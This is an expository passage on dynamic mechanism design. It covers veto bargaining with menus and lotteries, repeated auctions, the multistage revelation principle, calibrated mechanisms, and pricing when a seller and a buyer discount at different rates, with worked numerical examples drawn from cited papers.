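The remaining gain depends on having only two types. When ideal points are spread smoothly over a range, variation often gains nothing. Suppose v is uniform between 0 and 1, the agenda-setter's utility is linear, and the veto player has quadratic loss. Incentive compatibility implies that her utility rises with v at the rate 2m(v), where m(v) is the average policy that type v gets. A type with an ideal point of 0 can get no more than 0, and a type with an ideal point of 1 can get no more than 1, which is her utility from having policy 1 throughout. So 2m(v), averaged over all types, is at most 1, and the agenda-setter earns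 at most 1/2. It can earn this without variation by proposing only policy 1, because half of the types accept. It can also earn 1/2 by letting the veto player choose any policy between 0 and 1.

Kartik and colleagues find general conditions under which a fixed menu is at least as good as every lottery. They assume that the veto player has quadratic loss, and they allow her ideal point to lie at or below the status quo, so some types might reject any change. The agenda-setter's utility can be any concave function, although some results require it to be linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two.

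The most generous menu, *full delegation*, contains every policy from 0 to 1. It is optimal if higher ideal points in this range are never more common than lower ones. To see why, suppose the agenda-setter removes all policies strictly between 0.2 and 0.4. Types between 0.2 and 0.3 then choose 0.2, and types between 0.3 and 0.4 choose 0.4. If the lower group is larger, the average policy falls. The gap also makes the outcome less predictable, so full delegation is optimal for a sufficiently risk-averse agenda-setter even if higher ideal points are more common.

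Under full delegation, every veto player with an ideal point between 0 and 1 gets exactly what she wants, even though the agenda-setter has full commitment and the sole right to make proposals. If the agenda-setter knew the ideal point v, it would offer types below 1/2 a policy of 2v, which they would barely accept, and would get policy 1 from everyone else. In the uniform case it would earn 3/4 on average. The veto player's private information gives her a large rent, but no trades are lost, unlike in the sale.

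At the other extreme, the agenda-setter may offer only policy 1. Intermediate menus contain every policy from some minimum c up to 1. A menu of this form is optimal if the agenda-setter's utility is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two, and the density of ideal points is log-concave, as it is for the uniform and normal distributions.

Suppose the density is 0.6(1 + 4v − 4v²) between 0 and 1. It is 0.6 at both ends and 1.2 in the middle, so moderate types are the most common. If the agenda-setter has linear utility, the best minimum is 0.75. Types below 0.375 veto, types between 0.375 and 0.75 choose 0.75, and higher types choose their ideal point. This menu gives the agenda-setter an average payoff of about 0.511, compared with 0.504 from the best single proposal and 0.5 from full delegation. Since no lottery does better than this menu, no long-term plan does either, and the agenda-setter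 can offer the menu in every period.

Menus of this form give the veto player more choice when the agenda-setter is more risk-averse, and less choice when their ideal points are likely to be closer. The second result reverses the usual one in models of delegation, where a boss gives more freedom to a subordinate who shares the boss's goals. The results differ because the boss delegates to use what the subordinate knows, while the agenda-setter delegates only to avoid a veto, which is less likely when the two sides agree.

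Lotteries can still be better for the agenda-setter when the distribution of types is irregular. Suppose the agenda-setter offers only policy 1, which types above 1/2 accept, and unusually many types lie just below 1/2. Those types would accept policy 1/2 if it were added to the menu, but types between 1/2 and 3/4 would also switch to it from policy 1. A plan that spends half the discounted time at 0.95 and half at 0.05 also averages 1/2, but its variance of about 0.2 means that only types between roughly 0.45 and 0.55 would choose it. If enough of these are below 1/2, the agenda-setter gains. As a realistic example of a lottery, Kartik and colleagues suggest that a president who nominates a judge with few written opinions is in effect offering the Senate a lottery over ideologies.

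### Agenda-setters who cannot commit

An agenda-setter that cannot commit and must make one proposal at a time would have trouble implementing even the simple menu of 0.2 and 1. Suppose it proposes 1 first, hoping the high type accepts. After a veto, it concludes that it faces the low type and proposes 0.8, the most she will accept. A patient high type foresees this and vetoes 1 to get 0.8, which is the logic behind the Coase conjecture.

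Ali and colleagues show that an agenda-setter can escape this trap by making the low offer first, which they call *leapfrogging*. In their game, the agenda-setter makes one proposal per period until the veto player accepts, and the accepted policy then stays in force permanently. In the example, the agenda-setter first proposes a policy just below 0.2. The low type accepts because she expects every later proposal to be 1. The high type refuses because she would rather wait one period for policy 1 than live with a policy much too low for her. After a refusal, the agenda-setter believes it faces the high type, so it has no reason to offer less than 1.

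A seller cannot use this order, because the buyers with the highest values would be the first to accept a low opening price. Leapfrogging works because a low policy, unlike a low price, is unattractive to the high type.

The exact first proposal is 0.2δ, which makes the high type indifferent between accepting it now and getting policy 1 next period. The agenda-setter's payoff is 0.84δ, or about 0.83 if δ is 0.99. The agenda-setter may still be tempted to open with a high proposal if the high type is very likely. For that case, Ali and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which it tries policy 1 first and may leapfrog later. It also earns close to 0.84 in this equilibrium if the players are patient. So in this example, leapfrogging gives the agenda-setter about as much as the best fixed menu, but less than the 0.88 it could get by committing to a well-timed delay or the 0.92 it could get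 by committing to a lottery.

In a more general setting, they show that an agenda-setter without commitment can get arbitrarily close to the payoff it could achieve with commitment if both sides are patient enough. The result assumes that the veto player has quadratic loss, that the agenda-setter's utility is concave, and that ideal points are spread over an interval that does not extend beyond 1. It also requires that an equilibrium exists for every discount factor and every belief the agenda-setter might hold, and that the static optimum is a menu of all policies from some minimum up to 1. The last condition rules out the two-type example, where the static optimum is a lottery.

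The density with a best minimum of 0.75 satisfies these conditions. In one equilibrium, the agenda-setter first proposes the status quo. Types below 0.375 accept, since they expect every later proposal to be 0.75 or higher and would veto them. The agenda-setter then lowers its proposals from near 1 to 0.75, and each remaining type accepts when the proposal is close to what she would have chosen from the menu. The agenda-setter can stop at 0.75 because the types who would have refused 0.75 have already accepted the status quo. As the players become more patient, the agenda-setter's payoff approaches 0.511.

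In another equilibrium, the agenda-setter starts near 1 and lowers its proposals quickly towards 0, so a patient veto player gets roughly her ideal point. The agenda-setter then earns about 0.5, as it would under full delegation. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference between the equilibria to norms, meaning shared expectations about how the bargaining will go. In the favourable equilibrium, the agenda-setter sticks to its opening proposal because deviating would trigger the unfavourable one. Their general proof does not need this threat. They also show that when the best menu is unique and is not full delegation, the agenda-setter cannot get close to the commitment payoff with proposals that only fall.

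### One proposal or several

Committing to make only one proposal can leave the agenda-setter worse off than having no commitment. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) shows this for equilibria with falling proposals. Suppose a single voter has quadratic loss and an ideal point of either 0.2 or 0.5, and the agenda-setter's utility from policy a is again a. The low type accepts policies up to 0.4 and the high type up to 1. With only one proposal, the agenda-setter chooses between 0.4, which always passes, and 1, which passes only with the high type.

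If the agenda-setter can revise its proposal and both sides are very patient, it starts at about 0.6 and moves to 0.4 after a rejection. The high type accepts 0.6 because she expects 0.4 next, and both are 0.1 away from her ideal point. The agenda-setter doesn't need commitment to do this, because it wants to propose 0.4 once it knows it faces the low type. This would not work if the ideal points were 0.4 and 0.6. The fallback proposal would then be 0.8, which is above even the high type's ideal point, so she would always rather wait for it than accept something higher.

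An agenda-setter with full commitment can promise the sequence of 0.6 and 0.4, a single proposal, or a plan with variation for the low type.

| Probability of the high type | One proposal only | Free to revise, patient players | Full commitment to any mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

When the high type is likely, the best mechanism is a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal of 1, and being able to revise it hurts the agenda-setter. When the high type is less likely, the agenda-setter does better if it can make a second proposal. If the high type's probability is 0.4, full commitment raises the agenda-setter's payoff by only another 0.01. The agenda-setter then proposes 0.7 to the high type and gives the low type a plan that varies slightly around an average of 0.35.

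*The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022), an earlier version of the work, applies the comparison to school budgets. In New York State, officials whose budget fails at the polls may put a revised one to a second vote. If that fails too, the district must adopt a contingency budget that does not increase spending. In New Jersey, the contingency plan takes effect after the first defeat. The model suggests that average budgets could be higher in New York, other things being equal, although Evdokimov does not test this. New York's voters rejected no more than 2.4 per cent of first proposals in any year between 2015 and 2019.

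## Several participants with fixed types: what they learn between periods

A buyer who deals with a seller alone knows everything she needs to know before the first period, but a bidder in an auction doesn't know what her rivals are willing to pay, which also affects the outcome. If a seller auctions one unit per period to the same bidders and their values never change, the bidders learn something about one another from each result. The averaging argument covers any number of agents, so the seller still cannot do better than repeating the best one-period auction. To repeat it, the seller could ask for the bidders' values once or ask again in every period. With several bidders this choice matters, because bidders who are asked again can use what they learned from earlier results.

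### An auction held twice

Suppose two bidders each value a unit at 2 or 3 with equal probability, independently of each other. In the best one-period auction, a bidder who reports 3 beats one who reports 2, and a coin toss settles ties. A winner who reported 2 pays 2, and a winner who reported 3 pays 8/3.

If a bidder with value 3 expects her rival to be honest, she does no better by lying. Reporting 3 wins with probability 3/4 and gains her 1/3 when she wins, so her expected gain is 1/4. Reporting 2 wins only if the rival also reports 2 and she wins the coin toss, which has probability 1/4. She then gains 1, so her expected gain is again 1/4. A bidder with value 2 breaks even by being honest and would overpay by reporting 3. The seller earns 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 from selling only to bidders with value 3.

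Suppose the seller holds this auction in each of two periods and takes new reports each time. A bidder with value 3 who reported honestly in period 1 and lost knows that her rival has value 3, because she would have beaten a rival with value 2. If she won, the probability that he has value 2 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The table shows what she can expect in period 2 if the rival remains honest.

| What she knows in period 2 | Utility from reporting 3 | Utility from reporting 2 |
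|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| She won in period 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| She lost in period 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| The rival reported 2 in period 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

After a win, the bidder does better to report 2. Her rival probably has value 2, and she prefers an even chance of winning at a price of 2 to winning for certain at 8/3. If he has value 2, the seller gets 2 instead of 8/3, and half the time the unit goes to him even though he values it less. The seller cannot prevent this by keeping the reports secret, because the bidder learns enough from whether she got the unit.

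If the rival reasons in the same way, she also has a motive to mislead him in period 1. Reporting 2 in that period does not lower her expected payoff from it, and it guarantees that a rival with value 3 wins. That rival then reports 2 in period 2, as a rival with value 2 would anyway. She can report 2 again and expect a payoff of 1/2 in that period, twice what she would get if both were honest.

The seller can remove these opportunities by collecting both reports before period 1 and using them in both periods. A bidder with value 3 then expects (1 + δ)/4 from either report, so she is again willing to report truthfully. She still learns whether she won, and the seller could publish both reports after period 1, but she has no decisions left that the information could affect.

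### Honesty against an unknown rival and against any rival

This auction is only *Bayesian incentive compatible*, the usual condition for several agents, which means that honesty is best for a bidder given her beliefs about her rivals. What she learns in period 1 changes those beliefs, so honesty may stop being best. The mediated trade in Myerson's example had the same weakness, since the seller would lie if she knew the buyer's report.

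*Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility* is stricter. It requires honest reporting to be best for each bidder whatever her rivals report, so her beliefs about them don't matter. The seller in the example can achieve this by changing only the prices.

| Reports | Price in the first auction | Price in the second auction |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One reports 3 and wins | 8/3 | 2.5 |
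| Both report 3 | 8/3 | 3 |

In the second auction, suppose a bidder with value 3 knows that her rival has reported 2. She gains 0.5 if she reports 3 and wins at 2.5, and she also expects 0.5 if she reports 2 and tosses a coin. If she knows that he has reported 3, she gains nothing from either report. The seller earns 2.5 on average, as before. The first auction resembles one where the winner pays her own bid, while the second is closer to one where the price depends on the runner-up's bid.

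The seller can hold the second auction afresh in each period and publish all the reports. If the rival is always honest, a bidder can't gain by lying in either period. But honesty is no longer her best response to every plan the rival might follow, because his second report can depend on her first. Suppose both bidders have value 3, and the rival will report 2 in period 2 if she reports 2 in period 1. She loses nothing by reporting 2 in period 1, and in period 2 she reports 3, wins at a price of 2.5 and gains 0.5. The rival loses nothing by reporting 2 in period 2, since when she reports 3, he gains nothing whether he reports 2 or 3. If both report only once, before period 1, he cannot react to her report, and honesty is best whatever he does.

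The stricter condition doesn't reduce the seller's payoff in this example, but it can greatly reduce the designer's payoff when types are correlated. In the earlier example of two regulated firms that have the same cost with probability 4/5, a high-cost firm received 30 for its 6 units only if the other firm also reported high costs. With full commitment, the regulator could use these terms in every period and get the full-information payoff of 25 per firm. But a low-cost firm that knew the other had high costs could report high costs too and collect 30 for units that cost it 12.

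The regulator could instead require that, whatever the other firm's type, honest reporting be each firm's best choice and no firm make a loss. It can still use the other firm's report to choose each firm's menu. If the other firm reports low costs, this one probably has low costs too, so the regulator buys nothing from a high-cost firm and leaves a low-cost firm no rent. If the other firm reports high costs, the regulator buys 5.5 units from a high-cost firm. The regulator earns 22.05 per firm in each period, more than the 20 from a menu that ignores the other firm but well below 25.

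The averaging argument works with either condition, as long as the designer applies the same one to the long-term mechanism and to the static optimum.

An agent who can leave may also use what she learns to decide whether to stay. Neither auction gives a bidder a reason to leave, because a winner never pays more than her value. Under the regulator's first scheme, however, a high-cost firm that learns that the other firm reported low costs must produce 6 units without pay in every period, so it would leave if it could. The static optimum is therefore the right benchmark only if the agents commit at the start to staying, or if each is still willing to continue under it once she knows the others' types.

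### The revelation principle with many stages

In many repeated auctions, the participants' circumstances change. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, mention the weekly auctions through which central banks provide short-term funds to financial institutions. If a bank's need for cash differs from week to week, a single report at the start would leave out most of what the central bank wants to know. In separate 1986 papers, Myerson and Françoise Forges extended the revelation principle to such cases.

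In each period of a multistage game, participants may receive new private information and may take actions that others do not see. A *mediator*, who follows rules set in advance, collects reports from them and sends messages back. In the direct version, each participant reports only what she has just learned and what she last did, and the mediator privately recommends her next action. By the multistage revelation principle, any outcome that participants can reach in equilibrium with any system of communication is also an equilibrium outcome of the direct version. In this equilibrium, every participant reports honestly and follows the mediator's recommendations as long as she has done so in the past.

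Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, describe the proof in terms of imagined personal mediators, one controlled by each participant. A participant gives her mediator her private information, and he sends the messages that her equilibrium strategy prescribes and tells her which action it calls for. She has no reason to deceive him, since she could give him different instructions instead. If the central mediator takes over the personal mediators and follows the same strategies, a participant can still lie or disobey, but she can no longer change the instructions. She has fewer ways to deviate than before, so honesty and obedience remain best. The mediator plays each participant's strategy for her period by period, as the designer of a one-period mechanism does once.

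The mediator may need to wait before making later recommendations. Makris and Renou give an example in which player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice. If they choose T and L, both get 2. If they choose B and L, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 always gets 1 from R, and player 1 gets 1 from B and R. If the mediator makes all its recommendations at the start, the only equilibrium outcome is B and R, where both players get a payoff of 1.

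A mediator who sees player 1's choice before advising player 2 can do better for player 1. The mediator recommends T or B to player 1 with equal probability, then recommends L to player 2 only if player 1 obeyed. Player 2 is willing to follow this advice because the expected payoff from L is 1, the average of 2 and 0. Player 1 obeys a recommendation of T because disobeying would lead to R and a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Player 1 gets 2.5 on average. The second recommendation has to come later because it depends on whether player 1 obeyed the first.

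In the repeated auction, bidders gain no private information after the first report. Each bidder learns her value before period 1 and takes no hidden actions. By period 2 she also knows whether she won, but the seller already knows this because it chose the winner. Later reports in the direct version therefore add no information, and only the report before period 1 is needed. The seller can calculate every later outcome from the first reports, using coin tosses where the original mechanism was random.

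This also covers mechanisms that appear to depend on learning. Suppose the original plan was an auction in each period, and bidders adjusted their bids after seeing one another's results. The seller can ask for their values once, simulate both rounds of bidding, including the adjustments, and deliver the units accordingly. As with a single buyer, bidders can tell only lies that were already available in the original plan.

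Robert Townsend proposed in 1988 that participants report their whole history in every period, so that someone who had lied could later confess. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that these extra reports make no new outcomes possible. A bidder with a fixed value could use them to correct her first report after seeing the results, which the seller wants to prevent.

### Punishments that someone has to carry out

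Forges established the multistage principle for *Nash equilibrium*, in which no participant can gain by changing her plan when the others keep to theirs. A Nash equilibrium may depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out, since the situation that would trigger it never arises if everyone keeps to the plan. Economists therefore usually prefer a stricter concept for games with several stages. In a *sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, each participant's plan must be best for her after every possible history, given her beliefs about what has happened. After a surprise, her beliefs must be the limit of those she would hold if everyone, including the mediator, occasionally made mistakes, as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero.

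Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle can fail under this concept. In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C and then privately sees a signal, n or p, with equal probability. The mediator chooses A or B. Player 1 gains 1 if the two choices differ, but choosing C lowers her payoff by 3, so she would never do it deliberately. Player 2 learns only whether the choices differed and can then punish player 1, which lowers her payoff by 1. Punishing also lowers player 2's own payoff by 1, unless player 1 chose C and saw p.

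The mediator wants player 1 to choose A or B at random and wants to make the same choice itself, with no punishment. It can recommend one of the two at random, choose the same one itself, and tell player 2 to punish if the choices differ. This is a Nash equilibrium because the punishment would cancel player 1's gain from disobeying, and player 2 never has to punish. But if the choices did differ, player 2 would punish only if certain that player 1 had chosen C and seen p.

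In the direct version, the mediator can't give player 2 that certainty. It can't recommend C, because player 1 would not obey. If she chooses C by mistake, she will report whichever signal makes punishment less likely, so the mediator can't use her reports to punish more often after p than after n. When player 2 is told to punish, the probability that player 1 chose C and the signal was p is therefore at most 1/2. Player 2 expects to lose at least 1/2 by obeying and refuses, so player 1 can disobey without being punished.

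The mediator can solve the problem with one additional message, a "free pass", which tells player 1 that it will almost certainly ignore her later reports. She can then admit without fear that she chose C and saw p. Suppose the mediator sends a free pass by mistake, player 1 then chooses C by mistake, and the mediator acts on her report by mistake, each with probability 1/k. Together, these mistakes have probability of roughly 1/k³. If player 1 disobeys an ordinary recommendation only with probability of about 1/k⁴, the three mistakes are a much more likely explanation as k grows. Player 2 therefore becomes certain in the limit that player 1 chose C and saw p, and is willing to punish. The possibility of a free pass makes the threat of punishment believable, even though the mediator never sends one in equilibrium.

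The failure affects the messages a designer needs more than the outcomes it can reach. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the designer can still find every possible sequential equilibrium outcome from the honest and obedient Nash equilibria of the direct version. It only has to exclude actions that no belief could justify, given what the participant knows and assuming others will avoid such actions in future. One extra message is always enough to turn such a Nash equilibrium into a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome.

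With only one agent, the original principle holds without any extra message. After an unexpected history, the designer can replace her plan with the best one available without affecting any other participant's incentives. This case includes Laffont and Tirole's regulated firm, which has private information and makes hidden efforts to lower its cost. With several such firms, the general result no longer guarantees that direct communication is enough.

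The principle also holds under *pure adverse selection*, where participants have private information but do nothing except report it. The designer carries out every allocation itself, so it never has to persuade one participant to punish another. Every outcome of a Nash equilibrium in this setting is also the outcome of an honest sequential equilibrium.

Repeated allocation with fixed types belongs to this class if the agents bind themselves at the start. A right to leave would be an action, so it would take the problem outside the class, but it does no harm in the two-bidder auctions because neither bidder wants to use it. The case is even simpler because each bidder reports only once, before anything has happened, so there is no surprising history after which her beliefs could matter.

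Sugaya and Wolitzky prove their theorems for games with finitely many types, actions and periods, while much of dynamic mechanism design uses a continuous range of types. They point out that economists often cite Myerson's 1986 paper and consider only direct mechanisms, without quite claiming that this loses nothing. Their results justify the practice for finite problems of pure adverse selection. With fixed types, there is also a direct justification, which holds even if the relationship never ends. A designer who can commit can ask each participant for their type once and simulate the rest.

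### The same mechanism, used again and again

A designer that takes one report and commits to all later outcomes is using a dynamic mechanism, even if the outcome is the same in every period. Many institutions instead keep the same rules while people return with new messages, such as bids in an advertising platform's auction or applications to a lender with a fixed scoring formula. People can try different messages and learn from the results. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* studies what a designer can achieve with fixed rules when the designer has private information that the mechanism may reveal.

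In the paper's opening example, demand is high or low with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The buyer's value is 1 with probability 2/3 when demand is high and 1/3 when it is low, and otherwise it is 1/2. The seller charges 3/2 when demand is high and gives the good away when it is low. A buyer with value 1 believes that demand is high with probability 2/3, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer with value 1/2 believes that this probability is 1/3, so she expects to pay 1/2. Both are just willing to accept before they know the price, and the seller collects the whole gain from trade, 3/4 on average.

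If the seller uses this mechanism again while demand stays the same, the buyer knows the price after one period. She keeps taking the good when it is free and stops coming when it costs 3/2. The seller must therefore choose terms the buyer will accept even when she fully understands them. The best terms are a price of 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earn 7/12 on average. More generally, if the designer's information does not directly affect how much agents value the outcomes, the designer can do no better than if everyone had that information.

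With full commitment and a buyer whose value is fixed, the seller can avoid this loss if the buyer signs for all periods before learning the price. The contract sets the same price for every period, either 0 or 3/2 depending on demand. The buyer learns the price after the first period but is already bound by it, so the seller earns 3/4 per period. As in the repeated auction, the buyer learns something useful only after her last decision.

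*Calibrated Mechanism Design* assumes that the agent's type is redrawn in each period when it compares a repeated mechanism with a dynamic one. If the type were fixed, a dynamic designer would ask for it only once, while an agent facing the same mechanism repeatedly could experiment as much as she liked. Any difference in outcomes might then arise only because one agent could report many times and the other once. With redrawn types, both designers need a new report in every period, and both agents can learn from the results.

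The paper also assumes that the redrawn types are independent of the designer's information, so the agent learns about that information only through her outcomes. She is infinitely patient, so a finite period of experimentation does not lower her overall payoff. Under these assumptions, a dynamic designer's only advantage is that it can check whether the agent reports each type about as often as it should occur. This relaxes the honesty requirement, but the dynamic designer is no better at hiding its own information. When the parties can use payments, this advantage disappears, and both kinds of mechanism can produce the same allocations.

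The comparison requires types to be redrawn, but the result about repeated use also holds when they are fixed. An infinitely patient agent still ends up behaving as if she knew how the mechanism responds to each message. The designer cannot avoid this by making the mechanism direct. The agent's best message may change as she learns, so a direct mechanism that reproduced her behaviour would need different rules in different periods, which is impossible if the designer has to keep using the same mechanism.

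With several participants, whether types are fixed or redrawn also affects what they can learn about one another. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* assumes that each participant learns how her own reports affect her own outcomes, averaged over her rivals' possible types. In the first two-bidder auction, a bidder would learn only that a report of 3 wins three times in four at a price of 8/3, which she could have worked out beforehand. Honesty would therefore remain best if both values were redrawn each period, even with new reports each time. With fixed values, she meets the same rival every time and can learn about him in particular from her results.

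The paper applies this idea to an advertising platform that knows how often users will click on each advertiser's ad. Under standard conditions on the distribution of advertisers' values and on the platform's own preferences, the best auction still works when the advertisers have this information too, so the platform benefits from using its data to run the auction but not from hiding the data from advertisers. The paper leaves repeated play by several agents to later work, because the agents could then experiment strategically.

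## A seller and a buyer who discount differently

Almost every result so far relies on the seller and the buyer having the same discount factor. In practice, a customer often pays a higher interest rate than the company she buys from, and a young company short of cash may be less patient than its customers. When their discount factors differ, the seller can usually earn more than by repeating the static optimum.

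### Two sets of weights

Suppose the seller has a new unit in each of two periods, and the buyer's value for each unit, v, is uniform between 0 and 1. The seller's discount factor is 1/2 and the buyer's is 1. At a price of 1/2 in each period, buyers with values above 1/2 buy both units, and the seller earns 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If the seller instead charges 1 in period 1 for both units, the same buyers accept, because the two units are worth 2v to them, and the seller earns 0.5.

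The averaging argument fails here, whichever party's discount weights the lottery uses. With the buyer's weights, the lottery picks each period with probability 1/2. The buyer has the same incentives as under the contract, but the seller earns only 0.25, compared with 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 per unit of the seller's discount weight under the contract. With the seller's weights, the lottery picks period 1 with probability 2/3. A buyer with value 0.6 would then pay 2/3 on average for a unit, so she would refuse the lottery even though she accepts the contract.

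Suppose the seller's discount factor is 1 and the buyer's is 1/2. The seller earns 0.5 with the constant price, but can earn 0.75 by delivering both units and collecting 1.5 in period 2. The units are worth 1.5v to the buyer and the payment costs her 0.75, so she signs if her value v is at least 1/2. This works only if a court or someone else can enforce her promise to pay, because a buyer who was free to leave would take the first unit and leave without paying.

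### Why payments need a limit

In the first example the seller gains by in effect borrowing from the buyer, and in the second by in effect lending to her. These gains do not come from the buyer's private information. Bergemann and Välimäki rule out such gains by assuming a common discount factor.

If the parties can lend freely, there is no best contract, because a larger loan would always earn the seller more. In the second example, the seller could also give the buyer 100 in period 1 and collect another 200 in period 2. The buyer would be no worse off, and the seller would gain 100. In the first example, the seller could charge an extra 100 in period 1 and return it in period 2, at a cost of only 50 in period-1 terms.

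Over two periods, forbidding payments from the seller to the buyer is enough to limit what the seller can earn. The averaging argument, applied with the buyer's weights, still limits what the payments cost her. In the second example, they cost her at most 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375 on average. Each payment is worth at most twice as much to the seller as it costs the buyer, so the seller can earn at most 0.75. In the first example, each payment is worth at most what it costs the buyer, so the seller can earn at most 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

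This rule is not enough when the relationship lasts longer. Suppose the second example lasts ten periods and the buyer pays for everything in the last one. The seller can charge 511.5, and buyers with values above 1/2 will still sign. The seller earns about 256 on average, compared with 2.5 from a constant price, because the buyer's discount factor of 1/2 amounts to an interest rate of 100 per cent per period. If the relationship never ends, the seller can always gain by setting a later due date, so again there is no best contract.

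A model with a patient seller must therefore cap payments or let the buyer walk away from her debts. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) credits Tilman Börgers with observing that the gains from lending can be infinite. Zuo rules out such gains by letting the buyer leave in any period and forbidding payments to her.

### Posted prices

*Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) studies a seller who commits to a price for each unit. Each price may depend on what the buyer did before but cannot be negative, and the buyer may refuse it.

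If the seller is less patient than the buyer, it does best to offer a "big deal". In the first example, it charges 1 for the first unit and gives the second free to a buyer who bought the first. If she refused the first, the second costs 2, which nobody will pay. A buyer with value 0.6 accepts a price above her value for the first unit because the second is free. If the relationship never ends and the discount factors are 0.8 for the seller and 0.9 for the buyer, the first unit costs 5 and all later ones are free. The seller earns 2.5, which is twice what it would earn from a constant price and the same as it would earn if it were as patient as the buyer.

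A more patient seller would instead like to collect everything at the end, but the buyer would refuse the last price. The seller can still gain a little by changing prices. In the second example, Vanunts and Drutsa's method gives a first price of 0.478 and a second price of 0.565 if the buyer accepts the first or 0.391 if she refuses. Buyers with values above 0.565 buy both units, and those with values between 0.391 and 0.565 buy only the second. The seller earns 0.522 instead of 0.5.

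With a common discount factor, a price cut after a refusal lowered revenue because too many buyers waited for it. Here, waiting is less attractive to the buyer. A buyer with a value of 0.565 gains 0.087 by buying in period 1. Waiting would gain her 0.174 in period 2, but this is also worth only 0.087 to her in period 1, so she is indifferent. The seller does not discount the later sales.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of periods. Over T periods there are 2ᵀ patterns of buying and refusing, and the seller has to choose the 2ᵀ − 1 values at which the buyer switches from one pattern to the next. There are three of these cutoffs for two periods, seven for three and 1,023 for ten. There is generally no formula for the best cutoffs, so Vanunts and Drutsa find them numerically. In some three-period cases, a buyer who refuses the first price and accepts the second then faces a third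 price higher than the first. In longer relationships, the seller can stop adjusting the price after a few periods, and in their calculations revenue soon comes close to the best possible as the number of adjusting periods increases. The published version, *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Different Patience* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2019), concentrates on the patient seller and develops such approximations.

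### When the type changes too

With a common discount factor, a buyer whose value for the second unit is a new draw should pay for that unit in advance and then receive it whatever her value. Advance payment is less profitable if she is less patient than the seller. Suppose again that the seller's discount factor is 1 and the buyer's is 1/2, and that she may leave after period 1. The second unit is worth 1/2 to her on average, but she will pay only 1/4 for it a period early. The seller could earn the same 1/4 on average by waiting until period 2 and posting a price of 1/2.

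The seller does better by combining the two, charging a fee of 1/9 in period 1 and a price of 1/3 in period 2. This earns 1/3 from the second unit. Buyers whose second value is below 1/3 don't buy that unit, even though nobody had private information about that value when the contract was signed. The seller accepts this inefficiency because each unit of rent it promises for period 2 costs it 1 but lets it charge only 1/2 more in period 1.

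*Implications of unequal discounting in dynamic contracting* (Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral, 2020) studies this cost over an infinite horizon. A large supplier provides capital to a small firm that pays higher interest rates and can leave at any time. Only the firm observes whether its productivity is high or low, and its productivity changes at random from period to period, so its type is not fixed. The firm always gets the efficient amount of capital when its productivity is high, but less than the efficient amount when it is low, as in the regulator's menu.

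Suppose a firm with high productivity keeps it next period with probability 0.8, a firm with low productivity becomes highly productive with probability 0.2, and the firm's discount factor is 80 per cent of the supplier's. The table shows how much the supplier deliberately understates a low-productivity firm's productivity when setting its capital. A figure of 1 means the supplier subtracts the whole difference between high and low productivity. The figures assume that a low-productivity firm has no incentive to report high productivity, an assumption that can fail in this model.

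| Low reports in a row | Equal patience, from the start | Impatient firm, from the start | Impatient firm, after a high report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Many | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

When both parties are equally patient, the distortion fades, and a single high report ends it for good. It never disappears when the firm is impatient, because the next low report after a high one starts a new cycle, although the high report makes all earlier reports irrelevant. Krasikov and colleagues call this arrangement a *restart contract*.

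The supplier prefers a patient firm if productivity changes often, because a patient firm pays more in advance for profits it may make later. If productivity rarely changes, the supplier prefers an impatient firm, whose information rent is smaller.

### A seller who does not know the distribution

So far the seller has known how likely each value is, but websites that sell advertising space often lack this information. They sell the space through automated auctions. Many of these attract only one bidder, and then the minimum bid works like a posted price. The same advertiser may return thousands of times a day, which gives the seller a chance to learn what she will pay.

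*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who commits to a pricing algorithm and announces it. The buyer then chooses her best response over all T rounds. The seller does not discount, but the buyer does. For example, if she is advertising a film, an advertisement shown long after its release is almost worthless to her.

They measure the algorithm by its *regret*. For a buyer with a fixed value v, regret is

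Tv − (the seller's total revenue),

which is how much less the seller earns than if it had known v and charged it in every round. The aim is to keep regret low for every v between 0 and 1. If the largest regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero. This is a demanding standard, since even the static optimum falls well short of it.

Let D again be the sum of the buyer's discount weights. If her discount factor is 0.9, D never exceeds 10, however many rounds there are. Amin and colleagues prove that regret is at least D/12 for some value, using a version of the averaging argument with the buyer's weights. The uniform example gives a stronger lower bound. A one-period mechanism earns at most 1/4 on average when the average value is 1/2, so it loses at least 1/4 for at least one value. Regret over the whole relationship is at least D times this loss, or D/4.

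If the buyer does not discount, D equals T, so the seller loses at least a quarter of a unit per round for some value and no algorithm can succeed. If she does discount, the lower bound of D/4 on the seller's loss does not grow with T. For a discount factor of 0.9, it stays at 2.5 even over a billion rounds.

### Why impatience lets the seller learn

A seller who wants to learn from a refusal has to charge less after it, which tempts the buyer to refuse prices she would be willing to pay. A patient buyer can pretend to have a low value for many rounds to get low prices afterwards, but an impatient buyer would rather buy now than wait.

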